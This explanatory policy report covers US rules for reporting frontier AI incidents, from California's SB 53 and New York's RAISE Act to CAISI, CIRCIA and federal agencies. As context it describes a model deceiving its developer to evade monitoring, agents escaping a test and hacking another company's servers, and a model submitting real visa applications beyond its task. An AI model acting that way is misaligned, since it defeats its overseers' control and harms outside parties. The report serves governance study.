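# The missing federal recipient for frontier AI incident reports in the United States

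## What is a frontier AI incident report, and who receives it?

A frontier AI incident report is a notice to a government office that one of the most powerful AI models has caused serious harm, or has behaved in a way that makes such harm much more likely. The industry calls these models "frontier" models, and only a few companies can afford to train them. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring these reports, and New York finalized the text of its own in March 2026. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California and New York, the reports go to a state government office.

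Suppose engineers at a San Francisco company discover that a model running inside the firm has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California law gives the company 15 days to report this to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Cal OES must review the report and may, but need not, forward it to the federal government. The California law does not name a federal agency to receive it, and as of December 2026 no known federal law gives an agency the general task of receiving such reports. Yet the dangers that the state laws describe, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, would seldom be confined to one state.

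### California's SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required AI companies to undergo annual outside audits and maintain a way to shut down their models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 dropped both requirements and relies instead on companies publishing their safety practices and reporting serious incidents to the state.

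The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

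What they must report is a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
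- A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring out that behavior does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government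 and harm from information that was already publicly available in similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These definitions set a high bar. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the theft would be a critical safety incident only if injury or a catastrophe followed. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition, which also counts tampering with or theft of weights that leads to property damage. But that definition only determines which employees the chapter protects and does not widen what a company must report.

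Deception of the developer is the only category that can produce a report before anyone has been harmed. It is also the hardest to apply. The developer holds the evidence and is the first to judge whether the model's conduct amounted to deception, whether the setting was a test designed to elicit it, and whether the risk of a catastrophe rose materially. Most of the definition concerns risks that have already emerged, which is somewhat at odds with the California Legislature's finding that timely reporting is essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

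A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so it is unclear whether the period begins when an engineer first sees something odd or when the company concludes that the event meets the definition. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be a federal agency such as the FBI, but the company chooses the authority, and a local police department might also qualify. The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether a company that has made the 24-hour disclosure must still send Cal OES the ordinary report, so a cautious company would file both.

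The report can be very short. The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The statute does not require the form to cover the technical cause, the steps the company has taken since, or whether other developers' models might have the same weakness. A developer may, but does not have to, file an amended report when it learns more. An official could therefore need to contact the company to find out whether the danger continues, even if the report fully complies with the law.

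Cal OES must run the reporting mechanism, review what developers send, and, from January 1, 2027, produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents. It must also receive separate summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request.

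Cal OES can choose whether to pass AI incident reports onward, but when it receives a report of a hazardous spill, state law requires it to inform a list of agencies immediately. The provision, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, includes the State Lands Commission and the California Coastal Commission among the agencies to be notified of certain oil spills. SB 53 has no such list for AI incidents, although it would let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead if Cal OES designated one.

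Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can sue to recover. A smaller frontier developer, with a very large model and modest revenue, has the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Older summaries of the act can mislead readers about who receives the reports. An earlier text, in Counsel Stack's copy, required large developers to disclose safety incidents to the state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amending act, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the article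 containing that requirement.

Under the new article, reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the office implements the act and answers to the superintendent of financial services. New York moved the reports from its emergency managers and attorney general to an agency experienced in supervising companies. California, by contrast, sends its reports to its emergency managers.

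New York's law now defines a critical safety incident by the same four categories as California's, in almost the same words, and uses identical thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm. The point above about stolen weights therefore applies in New York too.

 

The New York and California laws set different reporting deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours and defines the start of that period more tightly than California does. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's approach, even though the amendment brought the two laws closer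 overall. A developer subject to both laws could owe New York a report 12 days before its California report is due.

New York's form has the same four items as California's, but its office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable general power. Repeat violations can also carry higher penalties in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets a maximum of $3 million for each violation after the first.

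| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer (more than 10^26 training operations) | Same |
| Reportable event | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four kinds |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
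| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| State recipient | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Annual reports begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Federal agency named as recipient | None | None |

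### What Cal OES has received so far

California already accepts incident reports through a secure online portal, which Cal OES links to from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page under the heading of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Developers use the portal to confidentially submit incident reports and their periodic risk summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but Cal OES may choose whether to review their reports.

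The number of reports received so far is not public. The Cal OES page gives no count, and the first official account is the annual report due on January 1, 2027. The same date appears in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's listing of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The annual report may reveal little, because if Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will struggle to describe them without identifying the company.

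The best public evidence comes from an incident that produced no mandatory report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of another technology company, Hugging Face. California lawmakers discussed the subject at a joint hearing on August 10. The California State Assembly's agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES among the speakers. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An agency spokesperson added that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

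Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports to Cal OES could mean that no qualifying incident has happened, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they have ignored it. Because the reports are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to tell which is true, though the high threshold for reporting makes it quite plausible that no incident has qualified.

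Pressure to lower that threshold has grown since. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Eight days after the study was published, Newsom's office released recommendations to expand incident reporting, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These are proposals, and the narrower definition remains the law.

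### Three meanings of "no federal recipient"

People who say that frontier AI incident reports have no federal recipient may mean that companies have no duty to report to the federal government, that no agency has a duty to receive the reports, or that no agency could act on them. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

No known federal law places a general duty on frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal body, although a particular event might trigger a narrower federal rule. Creating such a duty would not be enough by itself, because it would bind only the company. The 24-hour provisions in California and New York, for example, require a company to tell an appropriate authority without requiring any particular authority to be prepared to receive the report. A developer could therefore comply by contacting an agency whose staff do not know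 what model weights are.

An intake mandate is an agency's legal duty to receive and process reports. Cal OES has one under SB 53, and it is partly independent of any duty to report. For instance, members of the public don't have to tell Cal OES anything, but the office must still give them a way to do so. Without a federal intake mandate, a company that wants to warn the federal government has to find an official who is willing to listen. That official may handle the warning well, but nothing guarantees that the agency will assess it, protect the company's secrets or keep staff for this work after its priorities change.

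Power to respond is the authority to act on a report, for example by opening an investigation or ordering a company to stop. An office can receive reports but have little of this power. SB 53 lets Cal OES review, forward and summarize reports, but it leaves penalties to the Attorney General and does not authorize Cal OES to halt a model. Newsom's November recommendations would give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

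An agency can also have the power to investigate an incident that nobody is required to report. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though Cal OES had concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of it. His power to investigate did not depend on the reporting system, but he still needed to learn of the hack, and the details became public through OpenAI and the outside investigators it had let in. Federal agencies can be in the same position. The FBI can investigate a criminal computer intrusion without a law on AI incidents, but it must first be told about the intrusion or discover it.

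## What can CAISI do with an incident report?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. If a developer sent CAISI an incident report, its staff could study the failure, try to reproduce it, advise the company and write guidance for others. CAISI cannot make a company report an incident, order it to change anything or open a criminal case. No known law requires CAISI to receive these reports.

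### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced in November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST and asked it to develop tests and guidelines for the risks of advanced models. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024, whereas Britain had started its own equivalent with £100 million.

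In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and changed its emphasis. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but much of the testing work continued. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. He also told it to evaluate national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to reach voluntary agreements with developers.

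An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). By mid-October CAISI had been renamed again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's work is still mostly technical. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on draft guidance from the center. "Uplift" is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it, for example when trying to make a weapon.

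It is less clear who runs the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A developer's contacts at CAISI could therefore end up working elsewhere.

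### What the law lets NIST do

CAISI has no known statute of its own, although members of Congress have proposed several. The Commerce Department created it by administrative decision and could close it the same way. CAISI relies on NIST's general powers to develop measurement methods, run tests, do research with companies, bring experts together and publish guidance.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 applies some of those powers to AI. It became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing charter. Under the act, NIST supports measurement research, voluntary technical standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), revised the day after the September 2026 order, similarly describes the agency's role as research, testing, guidelines, standards and help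 in applying them.

None of this allows NIST to demand information from an AI company. Its mandatory computer security standards bind federal agencies, not private developers.

NIST does have compulsory powers in one unrelated field. After the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST send investigators to the site of a deadly building failure. The investigators can inspect the site and subpoena witnesses and documents, and nobody can use their report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A standards agency can therefore hold such powers, and NIST lacks them over AI because Congress has not granted them.

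Suppose the San Francisco company from the previous section, whose model has been deceiving its engineers to get around their monitoring, emails an account of this to CAISI on the day it reports to Cal OES. CAISI's staff may read it at once, but no statute sets a deadline for them or requires an answer. To check whether the model is deceptive, they need access to the model and to the records of what it did, and the company can refuse to provide either.

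CAISI might next want to know whether other developers' models behave the same way, which is probably the most valuable thing a federal office could find out. A company can't easily check this because it can't inspect its rivals' unreleased models. CAISI could, but only with developers that have agreed to testing. It would also have to be careful about what it told those developers, since it is a federal crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority.

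If the tests confirmed the problem, CAISI could recommend a fix, but the company could refuse it. CAISI's staff could then call the FBI, the White House or an agency with power over the company, and any further action would depend on the office they reached.

Advice alone can still work when the company wants it. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI found these flaws itself, during testing that OpenAI had invited, and both sides agreed they were a problem. A company that disputes whether its model deceived anyone has much less reason to cooperate.

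### The testing agreements

The government's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. According to NIST's announcement, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested new models from both companies.

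CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI policy.

NIST published only summaries of these agreements. The summaries cover access, testing and research, but not the terms on which a company can withdraw or the exact rules for keeping its information confidential. They also do not mention a duty to report incidents to CAISI. The full contracts could include such a duty, but nothing in the public record suggests that they do.

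Even without such a clause, an agreement makes a report more likely to reach someone who understands it. The developer already knows whom to contact, and CAISI's staff know something about the developer's models. CAISI might also discover a problem during its own tests. But the agreements mainly concern what a model can do around the time of its release, while an incident may involve a model that a company uses only internally, or one that fails months after testing ends.

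In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary arrangement. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order calls on the government to work with companies to protect information systems and keep adversaries from stealing American technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The order led to a testing framework, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Its main terms, as described in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), let companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. They also set requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and protect the companies' intellectual property. These terms fill some of the gaps in the public summaries of CAISI's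 agreements, but they do not cover notice of incidents.

### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

The federal government once required frontier developers to report to it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing the most powerful models or planning to. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations.

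Developers had to provide three main kinds of information on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept the weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous, and any steps taken in response.

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

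The order did not separately require developers to report incidents. Some incidents would probably have come to light anyway. For example, a developer whose weights had been stolen would have struggled to say accurately who possessed them. But if a model had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's servers, the developer could have answered all three items without mentioning it, unless the escape happened during red-teaming.

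Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for the national defense. The act also authorizes the government to obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and makes willful refusal a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. CAISI has never had comparable powers. Critics of the order argued that Congress wrote the act for defense supplies and that it could not support permanent oversight of a commercial technology.

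The first reports were due at the end of January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to apply the requirement and was also considering legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule to make the reporting regular.

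Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified the bureau each quarter if it was doing work covered by the rule or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions could have covered the three subjects in the order and other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. That last category was broad enough for the bureau to ask about incidents. But the timetable would have been poorly suited to emergencies. A company that had an incident just after one quarterly notice might not have had to describe it for about four months, whereas New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027.

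President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct. Congress had not voted to create the reporting duty, so the president could end it without a vote. Any future reporting requirement that rests only on a president's order could disappear just as quickly.

### The AI Action Plan and the October 2026 guidance

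Six months after the revocation, the administration took a different approach to AI incidents in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. A short section on federal capacity for incident response puts NIST, including CAISI, in charge of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, procedures and technical equipment that incident response teams use. The plan also calls for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its response playbooks for federal agencies, and for national security officials to encourage sharing information about AI vulnerabilities.

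The AI Action Plan did not call for anyone to collect incident reports from frontier developers. It could not have forced them to report, because it was a list of policy recommendations. White House officials expected to carry it out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

NIST discussed the subject publicly in May 2026, though its event materials don't show that the plan was the reason. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, considered how the agency might update its standard guide to handling computer security incidents. He distinguished attacks on AI systems from the use of AI to deceive people, as in a more convincing phishing message. According to the program from NIST (2026), a speaker from Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of incident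 response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

By October the government had turned to incidents that the AI system itself causes. CAISI, CISA and a security center at the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Most of the practices concern preventing, detecting and stopping unwanted behavior. The last three cover notifying the affected parties, the government and the public.

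The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for cases in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

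Both terms cover far more than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, which requires injury, a catastrophe, or deception that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the state standard. Many of these breakouts would count as control incidents. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers this case very close to the federal definition.

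The federal term is narrower in another respect, because an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary directed it, for instance by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. A terrorist who persuaded a model to help build a weapon would not have caused a control incident, and neither would a spy who stole a model's weights. Both events could be reportable in California if people died as a result. An office that received only reports of control incidents would therefore miss some of the most dangerous events that the state laws cover.

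According to Hoefer, the guidance gives developers a way to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near-misses. This is the closest CAISI has come to being a federal recipient. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies have put off creating a system for scoring the severity of incidents. Until they produce one, companies could describe similar incidents in very different terms, and officials would have no common scale for deciding which to deal with first.

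A company also has reasons to withhold details. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may record when the company discovered a failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Regulators and people suing the company would want the same information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, so journalists who request such a report from NIST might not get it. That exemption does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy.

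### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

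Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of these accounts of the Accord includes a commitment to report incidents to the government. Its audits could uncover an incident that a company had missed or not disclosed, but auditors normally report to the company that hired them, and the published commitments do not require the findings to go to a federal agency. The standards due in January could add a rule on reporting incidents, but the deadlines announced so far cover safety teams, auditors and controls.

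The White House nevertheless expects companies to report. On October 9, after Anthropic told officials about the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, issued a statement. They told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and called the process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies, but it quotes no clause that requires disclosure and cites no statute. Curi and colleagues noted that it also did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

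Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply anyway. The administration buys AI systems, controls exports and can hurt a company in many other ways. A smaller developer with no federal contracts would feel less pressure. Any company could also dispute what counts as an "incident", since the statement does not define the word.

The statement also left open where the reports should go. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the force assigned that question to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Hoefer, Michael is to design a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. He could choose CAISI to receive the reports, or use it only for technical advice. None of the co-chairs named by Curi and colleagues comes from the Commerce Department. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs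 the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court. A developer that reports to the force may therefore be telling an enforcement official about its own mistakes, which would not be true of a report sent only to CAISI.

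## Which federal agencies have power to act on an AI incident?

The FBI has the widest power to act on an AI incident. It can investigate someone who steals model weights, hacks a company with a model's help or uses a model to plan a biological attack. CISA can help the victims of a cyberattack secure their systems, and some regulators can force a company to withdraw a dangerous product. But each agency needs grounds from an older field of law to step in, such as a suspected crime or a faulty medical device. When a model escapes its developer's control without harming anyone outside the company, no federal agency appears to have clear power to intervene.

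### The FBI

The FBI would rely on criminal laws that Congress wrote for other dangers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids breaking into computers. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 forbids stealing trade secrets, with heavier penalties for thefts intended to benefit a foreign government. The weights of an unreleased model would normally count as a trade secret if the company had taken reasonable steps to protect them. Other laws ban biological and chemical weapons and cover attempts and conspiracies, so the FBI can act before an attack.

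Under the Attorney General's guidelines, FBI agents can open a limited inquiry, called an assessment, without specific evidence of a crime, as long as they have a purpose such as preventing one. To search a company's servers without its consent, however, they generally need a warrant, which a judge will grant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

A company can reach the FBI at any hour through CyWatch, a command center whose contact details are in CISA guidance. An FBI guide tells organizations to report hacking, trade secret theft, espionage and sabotage to the cyber task force at their local field office. No general law requires victims of computer crime to report it, so companies mostly use these channels because they want help.

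On the first day of an incident, the FBI can ask online services to preserve their records, initially for 90 days, while agents seek a warrant. Its Cyber Action Team can reach a major incident anywhere in the country within hours, according to NACD, an association of corporate directors. Agents can also warn other targets. In December 2026 the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other technical signs of attacks involving ARTEX, an AI hacking tool (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Companies can check their own records for those addresses before anyone is arrested.

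The FBI has no general power to order a developer to retrain a model or take it off the market. Agents with a warrant could seize the computers running the model, which would stop it in practice, but they would first have to connect those computers to a crime.

The FBI also encourages companies to come forward by promising victims, in its guide, that agents will not search for the company's own violations or share its information with regulators. These promises suit a developer whose model weights a spy has stolen, but they are an awkward fit when a developer's own model has broken into someone else's servers, because that developer is a witness and perhaps also a suspect.

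### Who does what in a cyberattack

If hackers are inside a developer's network and copying the weights of its best model, one agency needs to identify them and another needs to help remove them. These aims can conflict, because investigators may want to watch the intruders for a while, but the company will want to cut them off at once.

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, divides responsibility for responding to "significant" cyber incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other national interests. The FBI leads the "threat response", which involves collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its agency CISA, leads the "asset response", helping victims protect their systems and finding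 others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads a third effort, gathering what the intelligence agencies know about the attackers.

A company does not have to work out which agency to call first, because PPD-41 states that whichever agency learns of an incident first "will rapidly notify other relevant Federal agencies". In a serious case, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which may include the companies involved and state governments. PPD-41 is the nearest thing the federal government has to a ready-made system for passing on reports of AI incidents, and it could work well for stolen weights.

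PPD-41 gives no agency new legal authority, so agencies coordinating under it can do only what they could already do. It also applies only to cyber incidents, which it defines as events that actually or imminently jeopardize computers, networks or the information on them. It would not cover a chatbot teaching someone to culture a dangerous virus, because no computer would be in jeopardy.

PPD-41 also treats the company at the center of an incident as its victim. Federal responders will generally let an affected company decide how to notify other affected companies and the public. That is reasonable when criminals have attacked the company, but less so when the company's own model caused the incident and other companies need to know quickly.

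### CISA and the NSA

CISA mainly helps and advises. It can order federal civilian agencies, but not private developers, to patch or disconnect their systems. Since 2021 it has had a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment of a kind used in critical infrastructure, so that it can warn them.

Companies can report incidents to CISA through an online portal. In November 2026 the agency introduced a more detailed form, which asks whether an incident involved malicious software, social engineering, hacking or an insider (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). An AI agent that breaks out of a test doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, though it may use hacking techniques and its position inside the company is a bit like that of a disloyal employee.

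Within a day, CISA could advise the company, alert others with the same weakness and offer to send people to the site. The Secret Service's *Preparing for a Cyber Incident* (2020) describes this on-site help. It is less certain that CISA could help several companies at once. In September, it was still preparing to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

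The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, known as national security systems. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the NSA might be the only agency able to discover where they went. In the first day, it could search what it has already collected, pass warnings to the FBI and CISA, and direct the operators of national security systems to defend those systems.

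The NSA has no police powers, and it can't deliberately target an American company's communications without a court order. Companies can voluntarily share information with its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works mainly with defense contractors.

A standard contract clause requires some defense contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about a cyber incident that affects systems holding certain defense information, or that affects their ability to provide critical support to the military. A frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon could have this duty. But if it kept its commercial models on a separate network, a theft of their weights might not trigger the clause.

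The government is preparing a wider rule for contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. They would have to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026). An AI developer's duty to report under this rule, too, would depend on whether the government's data was at risk, regardless of how dangerous the developer's model was.

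### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could require frontier developers to report some incidents to CISA. It directs CISA to write a rule requiring reports from companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, finance, health care and information technology. Companies don't have to report until that rule takes effect.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. It sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley explained in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text is not public and that CISA may have changed the rule considerably. The details below therefore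 come from the 2024 proposal.

A company would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, counted from when it reasonably believes that the incident has occurred. It would have 24 hours to report paying a ransom to hackers. (The 24-hour deadlines in the California and New York AI laws are unrelated.)

#### Would the rule cover a frontier developer?

If CISA's final rule resembles its proposal, it will almost certainly cover large frontier developers. A CISA checklist (2024) gives two main ways for a company to qualify, one of which is to belong to a critical infrastructure sector and be too large to count as a small business. The size limit varies by industry. The law firm Venable (2024) calculated that the proposal would cover every software publisher with more than $47 million in revenue, and every large frontier developer, as SB 53 defines the term, is far above that limit.

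The other way is to meet one of 16 tests that apply regardless of the company's size. The information technology test covers anyone who knowingly provides software or services to the federal government. It also covers developers of software with privileged access to computers or networks, and some AI agents may well fit that description. A small developer that has trained a very large model could therefore fall under the rule.

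The proposal's breadth is also a weakness, because many commenters asked CISA to narrow it. CISA expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organizations by 2033, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. CISA could narrow it by dropping the size test, for example, and a developer would then have to qualify through its federal sales or the kind of software it makes.

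#### Which AI incidents would it cover?

The rule would be most useful for reporting stolen weights. A cyber incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the theft of a leading model's weights should easily qualify. The federal government could therefore receive a report of a theft under CIRCIA even if nobody was injured, whereas SB 53 does not require a report in that case.

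CISA would also get much more information than Cal OES gets from SB 53's short form. CISA proposed to ask which weaknesses the attackers exploited, what defenses were in place, what the company has done in response and who it believes is responsible. The company would have to send samples of any malicious software it had found and update the report as it learned more. If a company seemed to be hiding an incident, CISA could demand information and then issue a subpoena.

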